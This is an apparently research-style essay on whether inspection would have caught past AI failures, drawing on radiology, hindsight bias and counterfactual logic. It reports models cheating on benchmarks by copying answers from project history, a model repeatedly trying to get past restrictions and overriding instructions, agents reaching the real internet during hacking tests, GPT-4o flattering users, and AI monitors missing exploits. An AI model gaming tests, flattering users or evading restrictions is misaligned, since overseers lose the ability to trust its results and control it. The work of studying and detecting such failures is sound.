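
1 − (1 − s)⁶

An inspector who read 1% of the runs would have about a 6% chance of coming across the failure. To reach a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. The runs in question were also long, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each.

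Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, because the tester asked the model to attack. Existing monitors flag most of this legitimate activity. Someone who read all the logs without a specific question and reported anything that looked harmful would report nearly every run. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic's staff could find the incidents in two days because they were checking only whether the model had reached the real internet.

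These incidents therefore call for a different remedy from the failures of OpenAI's long-running model. No record of those failures existed until someone had run the model for long enough, so more careful reading would not have helped. OpenAI needed longer and more realistic tests. Anthropic's tests had already produced the evidence by accident, but the company lacked a reason to look at it. It is more plausible that inspectors would have caught the fault when the evidence was already on file, but this still assumes that they would have thought of the question that OpenAI's disclosure raised.

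### Hodoscope

A tool called Hodoscope tries to help people read agents' records without such a question. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, introduced it in April, before the test incidents came to light. Model diffing can compare two models' internals, but Hodoscope compares what groups of agents did:

1. It splits each agent's record into single actions, such as running a command. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason, and leaves out details such as file names.
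2. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar summaries have similar lists.
3. Software uses these lists to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each group, such as all the runs by one model, the software colours the areas of the map where that group's actions are unusually concentrated.
5. A reviewer clicks on points in the coloured areas, reads the actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

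For a group g and a point p on the map, the colour depends on

Δ(p) = (density of g's actions at p) − (average density of the other groups' actions at p)

Hodoscope can also suggest a reading order. It starts with the action that has the highest Δ, then favours high-Δ actions that are far from those already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar actions.

The main discovery came from Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a project. When the researchers compared 15 models, one cluster stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, which had been looking up the original code in the project's saved history and copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw in Commit0. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The researchers found the flaw without specifying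 in advance what to look for, although somebody could have thought to check for it because a similar flaw was already known in SWE-bench, another programming benchmark.

They also used Hodoscope to rediscover two known kinds of cheating, and measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case.

| Benchmark | Share of actions that were clearly cheating | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
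|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

This reduces the reviewing needed by a factor of 6 to 23. Zhong and Raghunathan made each discovery in less than ten minutes and no more than 12 actions. However, they had helped create ImpossibleBench, a set of unsolvable programming tasks, so they knew what cheating on it looks like. A fixed rule also decided which actions counted as cheating, so the measurements show when such an action comes up in the reading order, but not whether a reviewer without that rule would have recognised it as cheating.

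An inspector can easily fail to recognise an unfamiliar exploit. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent retrieved the answer to a SWE-bench problem from the project's history. Claude called it "a routine investigation step" and objected only after the researchers had described the exploit. They leave the decision to people, whom they consider the most reliable judges at present, but a person who had never heard of the exploit might also approve the action.

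Examples from Hodoscope can also narrow a later inspection. The researchers added six examples of cheating to the instructions for AI monitors. This helped two weaker models, but the share of cheating detected by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger one, fell from 86% to 58% at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers suspect the examples may have made it focus too narrowly on particular patterns. AuditBench's agents had a similar problem when they read Petri's summaries before they started asking questions.

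### What Hodoscope would have made of the incidents

Hodoscope might well have helped with OpenAI's long-running model. It needs a comparison group, and OpenAI had an obvious one in the earlier models, which gave up where the new one kept trying. Repeated attempts to get past a restriction would probably have formed a cluster that only the new model had. But OpenAI would first have had to run the model long enough for it to make those attempts.

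Failures in the security tests would have been much harder to find. A fault that occurs in only a handful of runs may not form a visible cluster, and one that is equally common in every group wouldn't stand out in a comparison. Several companies' models targeted the same real website, so comparing models might have shown little. The summaries would probably have made the search harder too, because they leave out specific names, and an attack on a real company could look just like an attack on the fictional one. An inspector could tell the summariser to note whether each target belongs to the exercise, but an inspector who thought of that would already know what to look for.

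Cost is less of an obstacle. The researchers paid about $35 to process 11,855 actions. If each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs had 300 actions of similar length, which is my guess, the same method would cost about $125,000.

### Limited use as inspection

OpenAI responds to the gaps in its tests by releasing models gradually. It argues that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so a developer should begin with limited use, watch closely, and be ready to pause. This is a form of open-ended inspection, because staff give the model work they need done and don't have to choose tasks with a fault in mind. With the long-running model, this approach met all five conditions for catching a fault, since it led OpenAI to recognise unlisted failures and act on them before a wide release.

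But limited use can still affect outsiders. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public submission, yet other people working on the benchmark had already seen it and used its method. Six later record-setting entries cited it. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had published something dangerous, people would also have seen it before OpenAI closed the submission.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, but objected that it didn't explain why its earlier system had caught the behaviour only after the fact, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. He also thinks that gradual release works only if developers use each failure to find and fix the underlying problem, and that the model was still willing to override instructions after OpenAI had improved the monitoring.

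Gradual release also depends on somebody reading the results. Anthropic's security tests were a limited use of unreleased models, yet one of the incidents went unnoticed for seven months. The people who try a model first may also use it differently from the public. Researchers who give it mathematics and programming problems are unlikely to find out how it talks to a lonely teenager.

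## What radiologists miss when they are looking for something else

A radiologist checking a lung scan for cancer is in much the same position as someone checking a model before release, because the scan may show something important that nobody asked about. Psychologists have measured how often trained people overlook such things. Radiologists have also re-examined cancer patients' old scans and measured how much easier a tumour is to see for someone who already knows about it.

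### Searching for nodules

Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Each scan had about ten. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. In a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, Wolfe explained that the radiologists "were looking for cancer nodules, not gorillas".

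Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. To catch a fault, an inspector must have it in view, look at it and recognise it. The gorilla was on the scan and many of the radiologists looked at it, but they failed to recognise it.

In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), a team led by the psychologist Lauren Williams repeated the experiment with real disease in place of the gorilla. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. In a second experiment, the team asked 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

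The second result came from targeted inspection with a longer list, not from open-ended inspection. The radiologists had a list of things they might see, which included breast masses and swollen lymph nodes. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) left the experiment out of their review, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, for this reason. The experiment is good evidence that adding a fault to the list makes inspectors much more likely to find it, but it doesn't show how well they would find a fault missing from the list.

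Another study that Hults and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one lesion in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average. However, every patient had a lesion, so the study couldn't show how many false alarms the more specific instructions would cause among healthy people.

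Naming a target doesn't always help radiologists find abnormalities there. In a third study, 37 radiologists examined abdominal scans of supposed organ donors. Some believed the patients were donating a liver and others a kidney, and all had to report anything concerning. They searched the donated organ more thoroughly but found no more of its abnormalities than of the other organ's, and only 44% overall. Radiologists expect to report problems anywhere in a scan, so they may have treated both organs as targets.

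Hiring experts may not solve the problem, because the evidence on whether they notice more is mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 67% of experienced police officers noticed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 42% of trainees. But in a video of an operation, 42% of anaesthesiologists noticed that the patient's head had moved, compared with 83% of medical students. The anaesthesiologists may have missed the movement because they were better at ignoring what usually doesn't matter. Standard tests of attention and memory barely predict who will notice something unexpected, so companies can't easily select people for this ability.

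Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers who have different expectations or goals, which fits the earlier calculation about teams that share a list. The medical evidence has its own weaknesses. Most of the studies were small, and several included more than one surprise, so someone who noticed the first would start looking for others.

### Old mammograms, with and without the diagnosis

Some women are diagnosed with breast cancer after a normal screening result but before their next screening. Doctors call these interval cancers. When radiologists re-examine the earlier scan, they often find a sign of the tumour, which may suggest that the first radiologist missed it.

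In *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, Harvey (1993) studied the earlier mammograms of 73 patients whose cancers were found by later screening. Reviewers who didn't know about the diagnosis saw evidence of cancer in 30 patients (41%). Other reviewers, who could compare these mammograms with the diagnostic scan, saw evidence in 25 of the remaining 43. About three quarters of the cancers were therefore visible on the earlier mammograms, but many only to reviewers who knew the diagnosis. Most of the signs that only the informed reviewers saw were areas that looked denser in one breast than in the other (asymmetric densities). Harvey concluded that overlooking them was not necessarily an error.

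"Visible in retrospect" also covers both obvious and slight signs. Vandendaele, Jidkova and colleagues (2022), in *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, had an experienced radiologist re-examine the earlier scans of 210 women, eventually with access to the later scans and clinical information. The radiologist found clearly visible tumours in 19% and minimal signs in another 37%. A lawyer could truthfully say that more than half of the scans showed something, although most of those signs were slight.

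A Norwegian study, *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), measured how the method of review affects the percentage of interval cancers judged to have been missed. Six radiologists reviewed scans from 231 interval cancers. The blind reviews mixed these with scans from 117 cancers that screening had caught and 373 normal cases.

| Method of review | Interval cancers classified as missed |
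|---|---|
| Individual radiologists, blind | 46 (19.9%) |
| Pairs of radiologists, blind | 54 (23.4%) |
| Group consensus, informed | 78 (33.8%) |
| Individual radiologists, informed | 83 (35.9%) |

Looking at the same cancers, informed reviewers judged that nearly twice as many had been missed as blind reviewers did. The standard of proof mattered even more. Counting only cancers that at least four radiologists had rated as probably malignant or worse reduced the number classified as missed to three, or 1.3%.

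Informed reviewers have an obvious advantage in knowing where to look. But the same mark on a scan also means more to someone who knows that cancer followed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an asymmetric density appears on 30% of scans from women with an undetected cancer and on 5% of other scans. If 5 women in 1,000 have such a cancer, the chance that a woman with a density has one is

(0.005 × 0.30) / (0.005 × 0.30 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 3%

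In a review where half the scans come from women with cancer, the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 86%

A radiologist could reasonably ignore the density when first reading the image and report it when reviewing the image after the diagnosis, because the diagnosis is evidence about what the density was. It is a mistake to expect the first radiologist to have acted on evidence that didn't exist yet.

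The example also shows why a blind review can still be too harsh. Nearly half the cases in the Norwegian blind reviews were cancers, so a reader who noticed this had good reason to be suspicious. In real screening, by contrast, a Swiss programme found 268 interval cancers among 151,233 women, or fewer than one in 500.

In *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers* (2006), Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne disguised old films as current ones and added them to three radiologists' daily work, no more than one a day. The radiologists didn't know that a review was taking place. The researchers classified 3 of 21 cancers (14%) as missed at the original screening, compared with 6 of 21 (29%) in an ordinary blind review, in which the radiologists knew they were taking part in a special exercise. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only three films and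 could easily be due to chance.

Even when a blind review suggests that radiologists missed a cancer, they may have noticed something at the original screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) studied interval cancers from the Swiss programme. Three radiologists read the old scans blind, mixed with 90 normal ones, and judged 37 of 119 cancers (31%) to be potentially missed. But radiologists at the original screening had held a conference about 23 of those 37 and ordered further examinations, including some biopsies, for 15. The screening process still let these cases through, as OpenAI's process did with the flattering version of GPT-4o after its testers had noticed something.

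The Swiss researchers also gave the scans to an AI system that didn't know the outcome. It scored each scan from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to show cancer. About half of the 37 potentially missed cases scored at least 50. So did 13.4% of the 82 cases in which the radiologists had found nothing, the same share as among women without cancer in the comparison group. At that threshold, the system did no better on those 82 cases than it would have done if the scans contained no trace of the disease. Subelack and colleagues nevertheless consider the 13.4% a sign that the system can detect cancers that people can't see.

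### Hindsight in the laboratory

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003, is the classic experimental work on hindsight bias. In one experiment, which the essay *Hindsight bias* summarises, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, and didn't tell a fifth group what had happened. The fifth group put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while the group told that the British had won put it at about 57%.

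People judged an outcome to have been more likely when they believed a report that it had happened, whether or not the report was true. If GPT-4o's update had made it rude instead of flattering, critics would probably have found the warning signs of rudeness just as clear.

Fischhoff then asked people who knew an outcome to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated what they would have known and what other people had known, and were largely unaware that the outcome had influenced them.

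Hindsight bias is smaller on average than its reputation suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier analysis, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which it described as small. That correlation is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses roughly agree.

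Not every experiment finds hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people rated events as less foreseeable after learning the outcome. But their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what happened.

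The experiment closest to the argument about inspection is *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski. They asked some people, before any flood, whether a city should pay for a precaution against one, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others saw equivalent evidence after a flood had occurred, and more than half of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A version of the task designed to reduce hindsight bias made no significant difference.

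People also judge a decision by how it turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a replication of a well-known experiment on this outcome bias, with effects of 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations in its two comparisons. Even participants who said the outcome should not count let it influence them. Anyone judging OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers would probably judge it more kindly if the update had succeeded.

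Warnings about hindsight bias do little to reduce it, and training people to think about their own thinking didn't clearly help either in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026). The 399 participants misremembered how confident they had been before a task, and the bias did not differ significantly between those who had been trained and those who hadn't.

Changing the order of questions worked somewhat better. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, some participants finished by judging an event as if they didn't know the outcome, and others finished by judging it with the outcome in mind. Two weeks later, the first group gave the true outcome an average probability of 54% and the second group 63%. A company reviewing a failure could similarly end its review by having staff reconstruct what they knew before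 release.

The surest way to avoid hindsight bias is not to tell the reviewers what happened. In the Norwegian study, the share of cancers that individual radiologists classified as missed was 16 percentage points lower under blind review. Hindsight bias may not explain all of that difference, since informed reviewers also had useful information about where the tumour was, but blinding removes both effects.

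### Scanning the whole body

If a narrow question makes radiologists miss things, one response is to scan the whole body and report anything abnormal. Private clinics sell such scans to healthy people, and the results give some idea of the drawbacks of open-ended inspection.

*How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (2026) summarises a review of 12 studies, covering more than 6,000 scans of people without symptoms. Radiologists found 17,961 abnormalities, or about three per scan. Of these, 91% were benign and 9%, or roughly 1,600, required further investigation. Laboratory tests confirmed cancer at a rate of 1.1%. If that rate is per scan, there were about 66 confirmed cancers, or one for every 25 or so investigations. In a later review of 9,024 people, 2% to 22% had a biopsy, depending on the study, and the confirmed cancer rate was 1.57%.

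Some of the confirmed cancers may also have been harmless. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when they detect a real disease that would never have troubled the patient. This differs from a false alarm because the laboratory result is correct, and nobody can tell from a single patient's scan whether the cancer would have grown. The figures above therefore can't show how many of the 66 or so people benefited.

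*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how doctors read images, describes a dilemma radiologists face over incidental findings, things that may matter but weren't what the scan was for. Reporting them can cause needless worry and treatment, but failing to report one that turns out to be serious is a common basis for malpractice suits.

AI inspectors also get many harmless findings when they compare two versions of a model, as the example with 66 false leads showed. Following up a lead is less dangerous than in medicine, where a biopsy can injure the patient. It mainly takes staff time and causes delay, though an unnecessary fix could make a model worse, much as unnecessary treatment can harm a patient.

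### How far the comparison goes

The experiments are quite strong evidence that people with years of training can look directly at something obvious and fail to report it because they are answering a different question. OpenAI's graders could have missed calculator hacking in the same way if it was already present in the A/B tests of GPT-5.1.

AI inspectors may not have this weakness in the same form, because inattentional blindness comes from the limits of human attention, and software can check every line of a transcript without getting tired. But AuditBench's agents and GPT-5.4-mini also searched narrowly, even if the cause was different.

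Radiologists have the advantage of knowing what a healthy body looks like. People's lungs are much alike, and a radiologist has seen thousands of normal ones. Even incidental findings are mostly familiar. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists don't usually find them by luck, because they learn to look for them and may have a search routine for each type. Nobody has a comparable picture of a healthy language model. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar latent can't look up whether it belongs there, and the next model will have different latents.

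A scan also contains all the evidence the radiologist will get, so the mammogram studies can separate cancers that left no visible sign from cancers that a reader overlooked. A model's behaviour, however, depends on what it is asked, and an inspector who finds nothing may have asked the wrong question or stopped too soon. The radiology studies are therefore better evidence about whether inspectors would recognise a sign of failure than about whether their questions would have produced one.

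The largest difference between radiology and AI inspection is how easily researchers can check a claim that somebody should have noticed a problem. Hospitals keep old scans from hundreds of cancers of the same general type, so researchers can calculate a miss rate and show the scans to radiologists who know nothing about the patient. Serious AI failures are few and very different from each other, and some of the models are no longer available. GPT-4o's flattery was also world news, so anyone testing an inspection method on that update will struggle to find inspectors who don't already know what went wrong.

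## Can the claim be tested, or is it unfalsifiable?

Somebody who argues that inspection would have caught GPT-4o's flattery could mean either of two things:

- If inspectors had asked whether the update flattered users, they would have found that it did.
- If inspectors had examined the update, they would have found that it flattered users.

The first claim is about the model and already includes the right question, so it is true if the fault left a trace that the tools of the time could read. Anyone with a copy of the update could check this in an afternoon. The second claim is also about the inspectors, who have to think of the question themselves or find the fault without it. Supporting it requires evidence of what inspectors would have done.

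### How people slide from one claim to the other

After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, the agency asked a team of experts how it could have unmasked him earlier. Lebow (2000) cites a private communication for this account in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* The team imagined various procedures and asked which of them might have exposed Ames. It could be fairly precise because it knew so much about his personality, his motives and his handlers' methods. But before the arrest, the CIA had to choose its procedures without knowing whom they were meant to catch. A procedure designed around Ames might flag hundreds of honest officers and miss the next spy.

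People often reason about AI failures in a similar way:

1. The update flattered users.
2. A test for flattery would have shown this.
3. Testing for flattery is a kind of inspection.
4. Therefore, inspection would have caught the flattery.

The first three steps are true. The fourth follows only if the inspectors would have run that test or found the flattery some other way. In step 3, "inspection" means one particular test, but in step 4 it means whatever the inspectors would have done.

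Suppose a researcher takes an old model with a famous fault, looks for that fault with a new tool and gets a clear signal. This is good evidence that the tool can detect the fault when someone knows to look for it, but it's easy to present it as proof that the tool would have caught the fault before release.

For faults that the public saw in ordinary use, the first claim is usually true but uninteresting, because some users must have typed prompts that revealed the fault. It can still be false. OpenAI had calculator hacking on its list when it replayed conversations with GPT-5.4, but the simulation produced only about a twentieth of the real number of cases. The first claim is therefore worth testing when a fault is rare, depends on conditions that are hard to reproduce, or is thought to be visible only in the model's internals.

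The two claims are related by a simple formula:

P(found) = P(asked) × P(found | asked) + P(not asked) × P(found | not asked)

Evidence for the first claim supports only a high value of P(found | asked). Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors who ask about the fault find it 95% of the time, that 20% of inspectors would ask, and that the rest have a 10% chance of finding it anyway. Then

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.27

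and an inspection finds the fault 27% of the time. Better open-ended methods raise the 10%. If they raised it to 40%, the total would be 51%, with no change in how many inspectors thought of the right question.

### The premise that the argument needs

Philosophers have long debated when sentences of this kind are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses a famous example from Nelson Goodman, "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." We accept the sentence because we assume that the room had oxygen, and without oxygen the match would not have lit. Goodman's problem was to say which background facts we may hold fixed when we imagine the change. Defining them as the facts that would still have been true threatens to be circular, because that definition itself relies on a counterfactual.

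One specific version of the second claim is that if OpenAI had given the April 2025 update to an interpretability team for a week, the team would have found that it flattered users. To test this, we can reasonably hold fixed the model, the tools of the time, the tests OpenAI already planned and its written rule against sycophancy, which a defender of the claim could fairly cite as a reason for the team to look for flattery. But we can't hold fixed the knowledge that flattery was the fault that mattered, because nobody knew that until users complained. People who know the outcome tend to treat it as a background condition, like the oxygen in Goodman's example.

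David Lewis proposed that a counterfactual is true when its result holds in all the possible worlds that are most like ours except that the condition is met. Write A > B for "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". Let I stand for the week's inspection, Q for the team asking about flattery, and F for the team finding it. The first claim is (I and Q) > F, and the second is I > F. The second doesn't follow from the first, because in the nearest worlds with an inspection, the team may spend the week looking for deception. It does follow if we add a premise:

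I > Q

(I and Q) > F

Therefore, I > F

Suppose the team asks about flattery in all the nearest worlds with an inspection. Those are then also the nearest worlds with both the inspection and the question, and in them the team finds the flattery. People leave out the premise I > Q, that an inspection would have included the question, when they move between the claims. A defender can do without this premise, since the team might find the flattery without asking about it, but would then need evidence that open-ended inspection works.

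The second line can't be shortened to Q > F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Robert Stalnaker. If J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that he would have been a traitor if he had been born a Russian, because the second conditional is about an American communist. Similarly, the nearest world in which someone at OpenAI asked about flattery may be one in which staff had finished the sycophancy evaluation that was already under way. We couldn't infer much from the results of that evaluation about what an interpretability team would have found in a week.

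On Lewis's account, we can also say that the team "would have" found the flattery only if it finds it in all the nearest worlds. If the team asks about flattery in only some of those worlds, and finds it only when it asks, we can say just that it might have found it.

### Changing as little history as possible

Historians and political scientists have the same problem with claims about wars and elections. In 1996, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such claims. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) reviews each of them. The table applies the criteria to the sentence about the interpretability team.

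| Criterion | Requirement | Application to the GPT-4o sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify the change and the result | State who is on the team, which tools they have, and what counts as finding flattery |
| Logical consistency | The change must not undermine the reasons for expecting the result | Explain why a company that would delay a routine update for a week wouldn't also have tested it for flattery |
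| Historical consistency | Alter as few established facts as possible | Add the week of work, but not a suspicion of flattery |
| Theoretical consistency | Use well-established theory | Show that models of this kind represent flattery in a form that the team could read |
| Statistical consistency | Use well-established statistics | Cite the success rate of similar inspections, including the failures |
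| Projectability | Make predictions and check them against new observations | Try the same inspection on other models |

Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply the second criterion. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because people would have invented cars sooner. Jon Elster replied that a society able to invent cars would have invented railways too. A sceptic could similarly argue that if OpenAI had been cautious enough to pay for the extra inspection, it would probably have finished its sycophancy evaluation as well, and so wouldn't have needed the inspection.

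Virmajoki thinks this kind of objection misses the point. When we ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100, we change the speed and keep everything else the same, without worrying about why the driver slowed down. That seems right if we want to know what an inspection can do. But Lebow objects that such "surgical" changes are unrealistic in history, where causes depend on one another. In his example, Richard Nixon wins the 1960 election and bombs the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A President Nixon would probably have sent American troops to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb. Likewise, if OpenAI had let uneasy testers block updates, they might have blocked the late-March version of GPT-4o, which also flattered users, and the April update as we know it might never have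 existed.

The third criterion, often called the minimal-rewrite rule, is the most useful one here. Lebow discusses the claim that public health measures could have saved many lives during the Black Death. People in the fourteenth century would have had to realise that human action could affect the spread of disease, and the authorities would have needed the power to restrict trade. Large-scale quarantines against plague came only in the eighteenth century. The claim appears to change only one policy, but it also requires people to have known more than they did. In the same way, an inspector in April 2025 couldn't have monitored the toxic persona latent, because OpenAI didn't describe it until two months later. Flattery is a much easier case than plague because researchers already had a word for it and OpenAI had a rule against it, while emergent misalignment before February 2025 is closer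 to the plague case.

Tetlock and Belkin also worried that each school of thought would invent "counterfactuals of convenience". The phrase fits the debate about GPT-4o, in which each group of critics recommended its own remedy. Virmajoki is less worried and would map the possible histories that each theory allows. That is a good way to collect ideas, but a company that can adopt only one remedy needs to know which works best.

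### Inspectors of that time, with their tools and budget

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) explains what evidence a counterfactual about an agent requires. In one experiment, an AI agent enters one of two identical rooms, each with a red pill and a green pill. The gate to the right-hand room is open, and the agent takes the red pill. To find out whether it would have taken the red pill if the left-hand gate had been open instead, a researcher with a simulator can reset the scene, open the other gate and watch.

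Without that access, the researcher needs to know what similar agents do. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to like red pills and another to like green ones, and assumed that an unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. When the unknown agent took a red pill, the probability that it was the red-loving type rose to 0.996, and the probability that it would have taken red in the other room was 0.992. This answer depends on the assumption that there are only two types. If some agents take whichever pill is on the left, a single red pill is weaker evidence that an agent likes red. The researchers conclude that without a suitable reference class of agents, nobody can make a meaningful claim about what a particular agent would have done. They also warn that even with such a class, the claim can't be verified empirically.

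The two claims about GPT-4o differ in this way. If OpenAI kept a copy of the update, researchers can check the first claim directly by running the copy and asking about flattery. They can't rerun the decisions of the people who worked at OpenAI in April 2025, so for the second claim they have to study a reference class, such as inspectors of that time with similar tools, budgets and numbers of days. This gives a success rate for such inspectors but doesn't establish what one particular team would have done.

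Whoever runs the test has some freedom in choosing the class, and the choice can decide the answer. Specialists in sycophancy would have done better than average, but OpenAI might not have hired any. A narrow class resembles the imagined team more closely but contains fewer inspections to learn from. The best protection against a biased choice is to define the class before measuring its success rate.

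Claims about history as a whole are even harder to test. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) say they have no gold standard for judging historical counterfactuals and settle for a "silver one". They estimated how much experts' forecasts about China would change if certain past events had gone differently. For the group most worried about China, greater past defence spending by Taiwan lowered the estimated chance of Chinese military action within ten years only from 39% to 32%. The researchers call the project a pilot, and the numbers came from their own reading of the experts' views. But putting a number on a supposed turning point can show that it mattered less than people assumed. Someone who thinks inspection would have caught the flattery could similarly put a percentage on that claim, and another on how often the same inspection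 would catch the next fault.

### When every miss has an excuse

Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations, so that a test can prove it wrong. He accepted that people can always rescue a theory from a failed test by adding an assumption, but thought a theory rescued this way loses some or all of its scientific standing.

Suppose a team examines a stored copy of the April 2025 update without knowing its history and doesn't notice the flattery. A defender of the second claim could reply that the team asked the wrong question. This will be true of almost any miss, because if the model has a readable trace of the fault, some other question would have revealed it. If the defender accepts this excuse every time, the second claim becomes unfalsifiable and reduces to the first, that inspectors who ask the right question get the right answer.

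The excuse can be reasonable, though. Virmajoki notes that a prediction may fail because the general principle is wrong or because one of the other assumptions behind the prediction is. The team may have been badly trained or had a broken tool, and it would be silly to give up on inspection after one week of poor results. Popper himself allowed new assumptions that make a theory easier to test.

An excuse for missing a fault keeps the claim testable only if it leads to a procedure that inspectors can follow without knowing the fault. "They should have asked about flattery" fails this test because inspectors would need to know that flattery was the problem. "They should have read the list of reward signals and asked how a model could score well on each one without giving a good answer" passes. Other teams can try that procedure on other models, and if it fails, its defenders should count the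 failure against it.

### A fair test

The second claim is therefore testable in principle. A blind retrospective test would need at least these rules:

1. The company keeps an exact copy of each model, the previous version, and the documents that inspectors would have had before the release.
2. The organisers limit tools, computing power and working hours to what was available at the time.
3. The inspectors don't know how any of the models failed, and the organisers remove names and dates.
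4. Some of the models have no known serious fault, and the inspectors don't know how many.
5. For each model, a team may report up to three findings, in order of seriousness, or none.
6. Before the first inspection, the organisers publish the rules for counting a hit and the result that would refute the claim.

The fourth and fifth rules prevent inspectors from succeeding by flagging everything. AuditBench's agents worked under far easier conditions, since they knew that every model had a hidden behaviour and could make ten guesses. The supposedly sound models may still have undiscovered faults, so somebody has to follow up any serious finding about them before calling it a false alarm.

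The organisers also need a strict definition of a hit. "The new version is warmer" describes GPT-4o's update accurately, but a manager could read it as praise. A better rule would be to count a finding only if readers who don't know the outcome say they would delay the release because of it. To check for generous scoring, the judges could compare every report with every known failure, without knowing which model each report describes. If the reports on one model match another model's failure just as well, they are too vague to count.

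Two comparison groups would make the result much more informative. One group would guess the faults from the release documents alone. If they do as well as the inspectors, the inspection has added nothing. The other group would examine the models after being told which fault to look for. Their success rate tests whether inspectors could find a fault they knew to look for, while the blind inspectors' success rate tests whether they would find it without being told. If the informed group finds 9 faults in 10 and the blind group finds 4, someone who treats these two claims as the same is wrong about half of the models.

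Even a careful test has limits. The inspectors would know they were in an experiment, and nobody would be pressing them to finish in time for a launch. If the organisers choose models because they failed in public, they also choose faults that the original inspectors missed or failed to act on. This is a fair way to find out what a new method would add, but not to compare it with the old methods, because most of the faults those methods caught never became public failures.

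A more basic objection is that unanticipated failures have too little in common to form a reference class. Success at finding flattery and calculator hacking may be little evidence that inspectors would find the next fault, which could be nothing like either. This is a good reason not to treat the success rate as a forecast. But most people who claim that inspection would have caught a past failure want that claim to support future inspection. If past failures are too different from one another for us to learn from them, the claim can't support inspection either.

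### What four hits in ten would show

Suppose that inspectors examine ten models that failed and find the fault in four of them. The best estimate of their success rate is 40%, but ten models are very few. One standard method takes as its lower limit the rate at which four or more hits would happen only 2.5% of the time, and as its upper limit the rate at which four or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. If p is the true success rate, the probability of exactly k hits is

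P(k hits) = [10! / (k! (10 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

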